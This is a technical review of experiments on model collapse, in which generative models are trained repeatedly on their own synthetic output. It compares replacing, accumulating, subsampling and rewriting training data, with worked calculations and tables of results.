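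The result also depended on how Alemohammad and colleagues drew images from the models. Most image generators have a setting that makes images look better but less varied. The paper describes this bias with a number λ, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean more. With λ = 1 and no real data, the digits drifted away from real handwriting until they were illegible by the tenth generation. With a lower λ they stayed legible, but the model eventually produced nearly the same ten digits over and over. In the augmentation loop, with corpora of the same size and the same share of real data in all three cases, the scales of the FID plots run up to about 1.4 for λ = 0.8, 4 for λ = 0.66 and 10 for λ = 0.5.

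The fresh data loop didn't deteriorate indefinitely. Alemohammad and colleagues started it with either 2,000 or 3,000 real digits, and after a few generations FID settled at the same level in both cases. However, each corpus in this loop contained 4,000 images, compared with 120,000 in the augmentation loop, so the two digit experiments don't show how much better fresh data is than old data.

Their simulations with bell curves give a better answer to that question. For each loop, they calculated an effective sample size, which is the number of real samples a newly trained model would need to do as well as the loop does in the long run. Comparing this with the number of real samples in each corpus provides the missing control. With fresh data and λ = 1, the effective size was always larger than the real sample, so synthetic data helped. With the same real data every time, it was smaller, so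 synthetic data hurt, except when the real sample was very small.

Estimating the mean of a bell curve shows why. Suppose each corpus has r real samples, and a fraction w of the corpus is synthetic, drawn without bias from the previous model. The new estimate is then (1 − w) times the mean of the real samples plus w times the mean of the synthetic samples.

- With fresh real data, errors from earlier generations shrink by the factor w each time, and new errors from the real and synthetic samples are independent of them. In the long run, the effective sample size is r × (1 + w).
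- With the same real data, the error of the original sample never averages out, because every generation repeats it. The noise from synthetic samples comes on top. The effective sample size is r × (1 + w)/(1 + 2w).

With 1,000 real samples per corpus and half the corpus synthetic, the effective size is 1,500 if the real data is fresh and 750 if it is old. At 90 percent synthetic, the figures are 1,900 and about 680. Synthetic samples add no information when the old real data stays in the corpus, but in the fresh data loop they carry information about real samples that earlier models were trained on and that the corpus no longer contains.

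According to this formula, the squared error with old real data never exceeds 1.5 times the first model's. Alemohammad and colleagues write that fixed real data only delays an inevitable decline, which is too strong for this simple case, although biased sampling makes it worse. (*Failure* here depends on the definition: *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes a loss that levels off from one that keeps growing.)

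Biased sampling also limits how much synthetic data helps in the fresh data loop. In the simulations with λ below 1, adding synthetic data raised the effective sample size above the number of real samples only up to a point, and adding more pushed it below that number. The largest ratio of synthetic to real data that did no harm shrank as the number of real samples in each corpus grew. In another simulation, Alemohammad and colleagues gave each corpus 1,000 fresh real samples and 10,000 synthetic ones, and varied how many recent models the synthetic samples came from. Using more models increased the effective sample size, with diminishing returns. Similarly, in Seddik and colleagues' token simulations, a wider window of earlier models delayed total collapse.

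### Four ways to fill a corpus of logical expressions

Briesch and colleagues ran their 50-generation loop on logical expressions with four rules for assembling the corpus, which they call data cycles. The full synthetic cycle replaces the whole corpus with model output each round. The balanced cycle draws equal parts from the original expressions and from each earlier model's output, and these parts shrink as sources are added so that the total stays at 10,000. The incremental cycle replaces 10 percent of the corpus per round. Only the expanding cycle makes the corpus larger, adding 10,000 expressions per round, including 1,000 new real ones.

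They measure variety by counting the edits needed to turn one expression into another, dividing by the length of the longer one, and averaging over all pairs. The result is near 0 if all expressions are alike.

| Cycle | Corpus at round 50 | Real-data share | Real expressions | Diversity lost by round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthetic | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% (by generation 39) |
| Incremental | 10,000 | about 0.5% | about 50 | 68% |
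| Balanced | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 30% |
| Expanding | 500,000 | about 12% | 59,000 | 22% |

Correctness, by contrast, improved over the generations. Nearly all the generated expressions were well formed. The first model was trained only on True expressions, but about a fifth of its output evaluated to False. Every expression was True by generation 6 in the full synthetic cycle, and nearly every one was True by generation 36 in the incremental cycle and by generation 50 in the balanced cycle.

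Briesch and colleagues suggest that retraining might help with correctness. In their control experiments, though, retraining apparently amplified whichever kind of expression was in the majority, rather than making the models better at logic. In the original corpus, the majority happened to be the correct kind. When the first corpus contained only False expressions, the models ended up producing only False ones. When it contained equal numbers of True and False expressions, the outcome varied between runs. Over ten generations, one run moved quickly to all True, one moved quickly to all False, one drifted slowly towards True, and two stayed balanced. A researcher who tracked only correctness in the original experiment would have seen steady improvement until the model produced only a single expression.

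Even a count of distinct outputs shows the loss of diversity late. In the full synthetic cycle, the number of different expressions held steady for about ten generations, while the edit-based measure was already falling steeply. The number of expressions then dropped to about 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21.

The four cycles rank in the same order by real-data share at round 50 and by diversity kept, but their shares in earlier rounds complicate the idea that the share determines the damage. The incremental corpus had a larger real share than the balanced one for roughly the first 34 generations. Its share averaged about 20 percent over the whole run, against 9 percent for the balanced cycle, yet it lost more than twice as much diversity as the balanced cycle.

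The age of the synthetic data probably explains part of this. At generation 50, the original data and the output of the first ten models together make up 22 percent of the balanced corpus. They make up less than 2 percent of the incremental corpus, because each round removes a tenth of the existing data. Early models still produced varied expressions, so the balanced cycle preserves variety that the incremental cycle loses. The incremental cycle also looked stable for its first ten generations, while at least a third of its corpus was real, so an experiment of ordinary length would not have revealed a problem.

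Briesch and colleagues also varied how much of the corpus they replaced per round in the incremental cycle. When they replaced a quarter, all diversity disappeared within 50 generations. At that rate, fewer than one of the original 10,000 expressions remains on average after 33 rounds, so the rest of the run uses practically no real data. When they replaced a tenth, the diversity measure fell to about 0.17 from a calculated starting value of around 0.53.

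In the expanding cycle, they varied the fraction of fresh data in each new batch. Diversity fell by about 11 percent with 25 percent fresh data, and by about 36 percent with 1 percent or none. The run without fresh data is plain accumulation, and after 50 generations its corpus is 2 percent real, the same share as in the balanced corpus. This run lost slightly more diversity than the balanced one, even though its corpus contains 10,000 real expressions, 50 times as many.

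The training schedule is a likely reason. Every model trained for 5,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, regardless of corpus size, so a larger corpus got fewer passes. About 2 percent of what the model trained on was real in both the balanced cycle and accumulation, but the balanced cycle repeated the same 200 expressions many times, while accumulation used a wider selection less often. The larger stock of real data might have helped more if the amount of training had grown with it.

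These comparisons rest on one run per setting, apart from the ten-generation controls, which had five runs each. The difference between 30 and 36 percent could easily be chance, and the difference between 22 and 30 may be too. The gap between those figures and the incremental cycle's 68 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Part of the loss in every cycle may also come from generating the expressions with a setting that favours likely tokens. The researchers expect every cycle, including the expanding one, to lose all its diversity eventually. Their data don't establish this, and the results for loops with fresh data make it doubtful.

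### Diffusion models with a constant share of fresh data

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses collapse in diffusion models as a shift from generalization, where a model produces new images, to memorization, where it reproduces images from its training data. If the images in a fixed-size corpus become more alike, the corpus contains less information, and the same network can memorize it more easily.

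An experiment can keep information coming in by renewing the real data at every generation. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) trained diffusion models for 20 generations with a constant share of 10, 50 or 90 percent fresh real data. Most of their experiments use points in ten dimensions that form five clusters. With 10 percent fresh data, the generated points spread out further and further. With 50 percent, they spread visibly but the clusters survived, and with 90 percent, the distribution stayed stable. The results were similar for small pictures of clothing.

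Their theory measures the distance between a model and the real data by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² over the real data, where q is the model's probability density and p is the true density. If a fraction α of the next corpus is fresh real data, each deviation q/p − 1 is multiplied by 1 − α. For example, if a model produces some kind of image 20 percent too often, a corpus that is half real contains it only 10 percent too often. The divergence squares these deviations, so it is multiplied by (1 − α)². An error made m generations ago therefore has a weight of (1 − α)^(2m).

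| Fresh share | Weight of an error after 1 generation | After 5 generations | Sum of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 0.01 | practically 0 | 1.01 |

If every generation added the same new error, the last column would give the long-run divergence as a multiple of that error. By this arithmetic, going from 10 to 50 percent fresh data matters much more than going from 50 to 90. This is only a rough guide, because Khelifa and colleagues prove the weighted sum up to constant factors, for small errors that shrink toward zero over the generations. They also prove that the divergence can't vanish if the errors never fall below some minimum. Corpus size doesn't appear in the weights, but a larger corpus makes each generation's new error smaller.

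*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, a later paper by the same three researchers, examines where such a loop ends up and shows that it drifts even if every model learns its corpus perfectly. In practice, a diffusion model stops removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise remains in every image. The next model learns this noise as part of the data and adds its own.

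With a constant share α of fresh data, this drift levels off, and the generated distribution approaches a fixed mixture of copies of the real data with different amounts of blur. A fraction α of the mixture has gone through one round of blurring, α(1 − α) through two, α(1 − α)² through three, and so on. The average number of rounds is 1/α, which is ten when 10 percent of the data is fresh, two at 50 percent and about 1.1 at 90 percent. The blurring damages fine details most, and separate clusters merge in the copies that have gone through many rounds. Without errors in learning, the damage disappears in the long run if each generation stops closer to the end than the last and the remaining gap shrinks to zero.

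Low shares of fresh data make the output spread out here, whereas the output in the logical expressions experiment shrank to a single expression. A score that rewards variety could rise as this blur builds up, so a fixed-size experiment needs to measure distance from the real data as well as variety.

The three shares also require very different amounts of real data. If the first corpus is all real, 20 generations use about three corpora's worth at 10 percent fresh data, about ten at 50 percent and 18 at 90 percent. The more stable loops received several times as much real information in total, although every generation trained on the same mixture. Someone with that much real data could instead train a single model on all of it.

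## Experiments in which the corpus grows and earlier text is kept

If researchers let the corpus grow instead of fixing its size, they can keep all the real data, so losing real data can't explain a decline in model quality. But each model then trains on more data than the one before, and usually for longer, which can improve its score even if the added data is poor.

### Small language models trained on children's stories

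Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 126 million parameters on TinyStories. Every generation started from random weights, so earlier models could affect later ones only through the corpus. Each model made one pass over its corpus and then generated as much text as TinyStories contains, about 470 million tokens.

They also ran the 9-million-parameter model on a fifth of TinyStories, with one pass or three. The table gives the test losses.

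| Model and training | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, size-matched replacement | Generation 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 |
| 9M, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| 9M, a fifth of the data, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | – | 2.62 |
| 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 |
| 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 |
| 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 |

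The loss rose under replacement and fell slightly under accumulation in every setting. For the 9-million-parameter model, the loss at generation 4 was 0.65 higher under replacement, with a perplexity of about 11 compared with just under 6 under accumulation. The generated stories also differed, and by generation 8 under replacement the largest model was inventing words such as "possibilitant".

By generation 4, the accumulated corpus is four times as large as the replaced one and contains different text. Size-matched replacement, which removes the difference in size, has a loss of 2.18. This is 0.21 below plain replacement and 0.44 above accumulation, so about a third of the gap comes from the amount of text and two thirds from its content. The proportions are almost the same in the runs on a fifth of the data.

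The accumulated and size-matched corpora differ in content in two ways. The accumulated corpus includes the real stories and the output of models 1 and 2, which is closer to the real stories than model 3's output is. The size-matched corpus has only model 3's output. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the real stories and regenerating all the synthetic ones with the latest model. In Seddik and colleagues' token simulations, most of the benefit came from old synthetic data, so the real stories may not account for all of the benefit here.

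Size-matching equalizes the length of training but not the total computation, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge. By generation 4, the models have generated nine batches (about 4.2 billion tokens) under size-matched replacement, compared with three batches (about 1.4 billion tokens) under accumulation. By generation 10, the totals are 54 and nine batches. This extra sampling can hardly explain why size-matched replacement did worse, because a larger sample represents the model that produced it more accurately.

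### Why the loss fell

Accumulation somewhat increases the error in the regression formulas, but here it lowered the loss, probably because the first models had not finished learning. They were trained on each story once, and the fourth model took four times as many training steps as the first.

The runs on a fifth of TinyStories support this. One pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56, and three passes gave 1.99. One pass over the accumulated corpus at generation 4, which contains the real stories plus three synthetic batches, gave 2.28. Adding synthetic stories therefore improved on a single pass over the real ones, but by less than two more passes over the real stories did, even though the three-pass model trained on less text in total.

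The falling loss therefore shows only that any damage from the three synthetic batches was too small to cancel the benefit of longer training. Testing whether they did any damage would require comparing each generation with a model trained on real stories alone for the same number of steps. Kazdan and colleagues later also saw accumulated data beat real data alone on TinyStories, and their result needs the same comparison.

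Gerstgrasser and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that a poor first model produces a poor first synthetic batch, which might then harm everything after it. When they varied the training time of the first model alone, the contrast between the two designs remained. It also remained when they sampled at a lower temperature, although the loss under replacement then rose much faster.

The listed losses run to generation 4 for accumulation, when a quarter of the corpus is still real, and to generation 10 for replacement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keeping old text helps over a few generations, but the claim that the loss stays bounded as the real-data share approaches zero depends on the mathematics.

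### Molecules and faces

The same researchers also trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, most of the increase in loss came in the first generation trained on synthetic shapes, and later generations added little. This looks different from the language models, whose loss kept rising under replacement, and it means the number of generations matters much less for some models than for others.

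The face experiments used variational autoencoders, which compressed each image into 128 numbers and learned to rebuild the image from them. To generate a new face, a model drew 128 random numbers from a bell curve and turned them into an image. The real data came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Each model trained for 100 passes over its training data and then generated 163,000 faces.

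The error rose quickly under replacement until the models produced essentially one face. It rose far more slowly under accumulation, though the generated faces still became less varied. They continued to differ in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

The model trained on accumulated data could still rebuild real test photographs accurately, including glasses and hats. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that it could still produce these details but had moved them to a small region of its internal space, where random samples seldom land. Scoring the model on how well it rebuilds real photographs would therefore show little wrong, even though glasses are missing from the images it generates, which go into the next corpus.

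Two differences from the TinyStories runs may explain the slow rise. With 100 passes per generation, the first face model was probably close to fully trained, so later models had less to gain from extra steps. Autoencoders also tend to smooth images in the same way each time, and errors that repeat in one direction keep adding up under accumulation, though slowly. The paper tests neither explanation. Its general claim that accumulation avoids collapse is too strong for this experiment, for which it reports only a slowdown.

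*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* reports a similar pattern for image classification. Dey and Donoho used four ready-made networks to convert small photographs into lists of features, then repeatedly fitted a simple classifier to labels from the previous one. With all four networks, the test loss rose under accumulation, but more slowly than under replacement. Some rise is compatible with their theorem, which allows the excess error to grow by up to 65 percent before it levels off.

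Researchers disagree about whether slow worsening counts as collapse. In Alemohammad and colleagues' accumulation run with faces, the FID score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any worsening as failure, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted the plateau as support for accumulation. Although a score twice as bad is hardly a success, the plateau is more informative about what happens in the long run.

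### Synthetic batches that grow with the corpus

Martínez and colleagues also kept all their data, and their image models failed within four generations. They trained a small diffusion model for 40 passes on flower photographs, with about ten photographs for each of 102 categories. They tried synthetic batches half the size of the existing corpus, equal to it, and twice its size.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that collapse seems to occur only in the last case, but Martínez and colleagues report worse images in all three. When the batch matched the corpus in size, the fourth model couldn't produce any flowers of sufficient quality. The decline was much milder with half-size batches, but the fourth model's flowers were still far worse than the first model's. The decline was more severe with double-size batches. Training for 80 passes instead of 40 didn't help, and the models began to produce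 noise after a few rounds.

Accumulation can be less protective when each batch is larger than the last. With equal batches, each new model has less influence on the corpus than the one before. If every batch is twice the size of the existing corpus, however, the newest batch always makes up two thirds of the combined text. Random errors can still average out because the later batches are so large, but errors that recur from batch to batch can't.

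Suppose every model's output differs from its training corpus by the same small error b, in the same direction. Adding a batch then shifts the corpus average by b times the batch's share of the corpus. The table gives the total shift in the corpora of the fourth and tenth models, and includes equal batches for comparison.

| Size of each synthetic batch | Real-data share at generation 4 | Shift by generation 4 | Shift by generation 10 |
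|---|---|---|---|
| Half the existing corpus | 30% | 1.0 b | 3.0 b |
| Same as the first real dataset | 25% | 1.1 b | 1.9 b |
| Same as the existing corpus | 12.5% | 1.5 b | 4.5 b |
| Twice the existing corpus | 4% | 2.0 b | 6.0 b |

This arithmetic puts the three tested schedules in the order that Martínez and colleagues observed. It also suggests that equal batches would not have prevented their flower images from deteriorating. At generation 4, equal batches leave a smaller share of real data than half-size batches do, and about the same total shift. With half-size batches, the images had already deteriorated badly by then. Equal batches have an advantage only in longer runs.

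The growth of the batches therefore can't fully explain why this experiment disagrees with Gerstgrasser and colleagues'. The tiny dataset and simple model probably matter more, since a model trained on ten flowers of each kind makes large errors from the start. The evidence is also weaker, because Martínez and colleagues judged the flowers by eye, reported no score and called their results preliminary. Their follow-up, *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2023), found degeneration and loss of diversity with several datasets. However, it used replacement, which they describe as a worst case, so it doesn't show whether larger datasets would have prevented degeneration in the accumulating version.

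Schaeffer and colleagues note that the main theoretical results in favour of accumulation assume that synthetic data grows by a constant amount per generation, and that some require it not to grow faster. Experiments with equal batches do not show that accumulation prevents collapse on a web where each generation adds more synthetic text than the last.

### Fine-tuning larger models

The largest models in this group of experiments are Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned. They chose fine-tuning because it was one of three settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had reported collapse, along with fitting Gaussian distributions and kernel density estimation. They wanted to test whether models would still collapse in these settings if the old data was kept.

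The real data was HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset for training models to follow instructions. Each model generated about 12,500 examples for the next corpus. Over ten generations, the test loss on real examples rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation for all three model sizes, even though only a tenth of the accumulated corpus was real by the end. This extends the TinyStories result to longer runs and to models more than 200 times as large, though these models had learned from a vast amount of other text before the loop began.

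In the kernel density experiments, which ran for 100 generations on simple two- and three-dimensional shapes, accumulation sometimes gave a lower loss than real data alone. Kazdan and colleagues explain that synthetic points fill the gaps between real ones. Their appendix also describes how, if the kernels over the data points start out too narrow, the blur from repeated sampling improves the fit for a while and then makes it worse. So an apparent benefit of synthetic data can come from a badly tuned first model, much as it can come from an undertrained model on TinyStories.

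A stable average loss can also hide uneven changes in what a model can do. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) breaks down the performance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of school mathematics problems by the skills they require. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, the model's command of these skills was uneven. The training loop is harsher than Kazdan and colleagues' in one respect, because the model generates the instructions as well as the answers, but the result is still a reason to measure abilities separately when a corpus accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no work connecting the choice between keeping and discarding data to any definition of collapse other than average loss. The disappearing glasses in the face experiment and the diversity counts for Briesch and colleagues' expanding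 cycle suggest that this connection is worth studying.

### A growing pool with a fixed training budget

Kazdan and colleagues compared replacement, accumulation and fixed-budget subsampling, which caps the compute used to train each model. They tested five settings: Gaussian distributions, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning and training from scratch on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss under subsampling was between the losses under replacement and accumulation.

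This design also rules out longer training as the explanation if loss stays under control, because every model gets the same number of examples. It therefore tests the effect of the data's content more cleanly than accumulation does. Shi and colleagues adopted it for image diffusion models as a practical compromise and trained a new model from scratch in each generation.

The paper reports "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" in its abstract but states in the main text that test losses "typically plateau". In their summary for lay readers, Kazdan and colleagues go further and say that collapse is contained as long as models train on a mixture of real and synthetic data. A slow decline and a plateau would lead to very different results by the hundredth generation, and the language-model runs, at about ten generations, are too short to show which occurs.

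Simulations also have not settled whether the error stays bounded under subsampling. Dey and Donoho ran a million simulations of a simple estimation problem, each for 100 generations. The error under subsampling seemed to level off at a higher value than under accumulation, but they write that it might still be diverging slowly. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that no one had proved a theory for the subsampling design.

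One very simple case can be solved with a short calculation. Each model estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, and the first model's expected squared error is set to 1.

1. Each later model sees only n of the t × n items in the pool. This small sample adds an error of its own, with an expected square of up to 1.
2. The model's synthetic batch carries that error into the pool, along with fresh sampling noise.
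3. The new batch is only a small part of the pool, 1/t at generation t, so its effect on the squared error of the pool shrinks as 1/t².

These effects add up to a finite total, so the error does level off.

| Design | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | none |
| Fixed-budget subsampling | 2.65 | 2.91 | 2.93 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

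Between generations 10 and 100, the error under subsampling rises by about a tenth, which observers could reasonably call either gradual degradation or a plateau. About 1.0 of the final error of 2.93 comes from the small sample that the latest model trains on, not from lasting damage to the data. A model trained on the entire pool at that point would have an error of about 1.93.

The calculation covers only random errors, not repeated ones, so a flat curve after ten generations of language models still does not prove that there is a limit.

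### Amount of real data against its share

As an accumulated corpus grows, the amount of real data stays the same while its share falls. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the amount or the share matters more for test loss. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HelpSteer2, had it generate 100,000 answers, and discarded those longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000. They then fine-tuned new models on many mixtures, with between 128 and 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

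In this experiment, the amount of real data predicted the test loss better than the real-data share did. A line fitted to one over the square root of the amount accounted for 59% of the variation in the loss (R² = 0.59), while a line fitted to the logarithm of the share accounted for 34% (R² = 0.34). Both factors matter, because adding either one to a model that already contained the other improved the fit by far more than chance would explain.

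The difference between the R² values of 0.59 and 0.34 depends partly on the mixtures that the researchers chose, and other mixtures could reverse the order. They varied the number of real examples almost a hundredfold, and a factor that varies widely can explain more of the variation in the results. Adding real examples also raises the share of real data, so the two factors overlap. The square-root formula comes from statistical theory, but the researchers chose the logarithm after looking at the data.

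With 1,024 real examples or fewer, a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss, and about 1,024 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples, additional synthetic data almost always raised the loss. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the real data did.

The benefit seen with few real examples may not occur in actual recursive training. The model that produced the synthetic answers had apparently trained on the full dataset of about 12,500 examples. A new model trained on 128 real examples and 1,024 synthetic ones therefore received indirect information about thousands of real examples missing from its own corpus. Someone with only 128 real examples would have to generate synthetic data with a model trained on those 128, and that data could be much less useful.

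Other single-generation studies also disagree about the effect of mixing real and synthetic data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, pretrained language models on different mixtures and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found in larger experiments that the right kind of synthetic text, in the right proportion, can help substantially, while textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns associated with collapse. That study explicitly limits its conclusions to one round of training. The kind of synthetic data seems to matter at least as much as its share.

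The same limit applies to Kazdan and colleagues' mixtures. One model, trained only on real data, generated all their synthetic answers. In a loop, a series of models generates the synthetic data, and the quality of each batch depends on the mixtures that earlier models trained on. A low share of real data might do little harm in one round but make each successive batch slightly worse. A large stock of real data might help more than the one-round test suggests, because it improves every later generator as well as the current model.

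Accumulation with equal batches alone can't separate the two factors, because the real-data share is 1/t whatever the size of the initial corpus. Researchers would have to choose the size of the synthetic batches independently. For example, they could start one loop with 1,000 real examples and another with 10,000, and add 1,000 synthetic examples to each per generation. The first loop's corpus would be 10 percent real at generation 10, and the second's would reach that share only at generation 91. Comparing the loops at equal shares would therefore mean comparing models from very different generations, so a third loop would need 10,000 real examples and batches of 10,000. It would match the first loop's share at every generation with ten times as much real data. Its total corpus would also be ten times as large, so for a fair comparison its models would have to train for the same number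 of steps as the others.

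## Experiments in which the corpus grows and earlier text is rewritten

Accumulation assumes that old text stays as people wrote it. On the web, publishers revise pages after they appear, and some now use language models to do it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed an extreme version of this, in which the latest model rewrites everything in the corpus except the newest portion. The corpus still grows as fast as an accumulated one and has the same share of human text at every stage.

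### Six splits in six stages

They cut a real dataset into equal parts, called splits, and train in stages, their term for generations:

1. Train a language model on the first split.
2. Have the model regenerate the whole corpus that it has just trained on, and discard the old version.
3. Add the next split, exactly as people wrote it.
4. Continue training the same model on the enlarged corpus, so that it keeps its weights.
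5. Go back to step 2 until every split is in use.

The paper numbers the splits inconsistently. The table below counts splits and stages from 1, so the paper's models M0 to M5 belong to stages 1 to 6.

| Stage | Splits in the corpus | Share of fresh human text | Splits regenerated for this stage | Rewrites of each split, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1, 0 |
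| 3 | 3 | 33% | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 17% | 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Total | 21 | | 15 | |

Over the whole run, the model trains on 21 splits' worth of text and regenerates 15 splits' worth. At stage 6, the corpus is as long as the original dataset, but five sixths of it is machine-written.

The added human text is new to the training loop but probably not to the models. The researchers used two small models, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1b, already trained on huge amounts of web text that almost certainly included many of the Wikipedia articles in WikiText, their main dataset.

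The paper's appendix follows one passage, about the basketball player Michael Jordan admitting to reckless gambling in a television interview, through all six models. In the first model's version, "the FBI of 60 Minutes" questions Jordan, where the original had a CBS journalist. In the fourth version, Jordan claims never to have gambled. The fifth adds a false claim that the basketball league fined him $50,000. The errors build up unevenly. The second version is identical to the first, and one garbled clause from the first version remains in all six.

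Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues explain that a language model can't go back to correct a mistake, so it continues with a story that is coherent but false. The next round of training in their loop uses that false story as data. A single hand-picked passage can't show how often this happens, but it shows a kind of damage that accumulation prevents in the original text.

### The same share with different contents

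Accumulation with equal batches matches this loop in real-data share and in the amount of training text, but most other things differ.

| By stage 6 | Rewriting with fresh additions | Accumulation with equal batches |
|---|---|---|
| Human text in the corpus | one new split | the original batch |
| The other five sixths | five older splits, all regenerated by model 5 | one batch from each of models 1 to 5 |
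| Different human text used so far | 6 splits | 1 batch |
| Text trained on so far | 21 splits' worth | 21 batches |
| Text generated so far | 15 splits' worth | 5 batches |

The total exposure to human text is also the same, at 6 of the 21 portions. Under accumulation, the models see the same original text at all six generations, while the rewriting loop uses six different human texts, each in its original form for one stage. The rewriting loop therefore supplies more distinct human text, but the older text degrades as it is rewritten.

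Repeatedly estimating a bell curve's mean shows roughly how much this matters. In this example, regenerating a split means drawing the same number of new points from the latest estimate, and the first model's expected squared error is set to 1.

1. The estimate at stage t averages t splits. One is real, and the other t − 1 are centred on the previous estimate.
2. Each split adds its own sampling noise. So t times the new error equals t − 1 times the previous error, plus noise with variance t.
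3. Adding up the noise from all stages gives an expected squared error of (1 + 2 + ... + t)/t², which simplifies to (t + 1)/(2t).

This error falls towards one half. The estimate improves because each stage adds real points that no earlier model was trained on, and the estimate retains information from those points after the points themselves are gone.

The result is different if each regeneration also shifts the data by a small amount b, always in the same direction. The average split at stage t has gone through (t − 1)/2 regenerations, so the corpus has shifted by b(t − 1)/2. This shift grows half as fast as under replacement, but much faster than under accumulation.

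| Design | Real-data share at stage t | Random squared error, stage 6 | Stage 100 | Repeated shift, stage 6 | Stage 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with fresh additions | 1/t | 0.58 | 0.51 | 2.5 b | 49.5 b |
| Accumulation | 1/t | 1.49 | 1.63 | 1.45 b | 4.2 b |
| Fresh additions without rewriting | 1 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting earlier text while adding new text does better than accumulation when errors are random, but when errors repeat it does worse, and the gap keeps growing. Either design can therefore come out ahead, even if both have the same share of real data at every stage. The exact numbers won't carry over to language models, because a model rewriting a passage usually stays closer to the old wording than a fresh draw from a bell curve does to the old points.

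### How realistic the rewriting is

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed their loop to meet the conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues consider realistic. They let the corpus grow because developers train on more data over time, and they added fresh human text because people keep writing even as the human share falls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had left adding fresh real data at each generation to future work, so this part of the design also tests something new.

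The researchers chose the number of stages partly to make collapse visible, but because the splits come from a fixed dataset, this number also changes what the experiment tests. With twelve stages instead of six, each split would be half as large, so the first model would train on only a twelfth of the data. Total training across all stages would rise from 3.5 to 6.5 times the size of the dataset, and the models would rewrite the oldest text 11 times instead of five.

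The rewriting conflicts with another of Schaeffer and colleagues' conditions, that "real data are not deleted en masse" after each round, because this loop deletes every human split after one stage.

For that to happen in practice, someone would have to replace a human-written page with a machine's version, and developers would have to lose the original. The first could easily happen, since website owners can update old articles with a language model, and companies can do the same with manuals and product descriptions. The second is much less likely for established developers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI labs have already collected human text from before synthetic content became widespread, and public web archives also hold old versions of pages. The risk is greater for a newcomer that crawled only today's web, or a company that trains on internal documents and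 keeps only the latest version of each. Developers also rephrase training text on purpose, but they can keep the originals and have a good model rephrase them once, so they have little reason to rephrase the rephrased version.

Even where originals disappear, a model is unlikely to rewrite every old page between two rounds of training. If models rewrote a random tenth of the old text at each stage, 78 percent of the corpus would still be in its original wording at stage 6. If they rewrote half, 33 percent would be, compared with 17 percent in the actual loop, which rewrites all of it. The design is best seen as a stress test for the loss of originals, and we could learn more about the web from an experiment that varied the fraction rewritten.

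The loop also uses one model throughout, while many models write and edit text on the web. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest simulating several interacting models in future work.

### Rewriting without retraining

At each stage of this loop, the text drifts because a model rewrites it, and the model changes because it trains on the results. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied only the drift in the text in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds, without any training. Each call to the model included only the instructions and the latest version of the sentence. They took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book chapters, film scripts and BBC news) and tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

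When a model always chose the most likely next token, the sentence usually settled within a few rounds on one version or a short cycle of versions. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", a Qwen model alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama switched between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins", without returning to the original "we". When the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, they produced many more distinct sentences, and the similarity between successive versions rose and fell without a clear trend. Longer sentences generally produced more variants, but this pattern was weak or absent for the film scripts.

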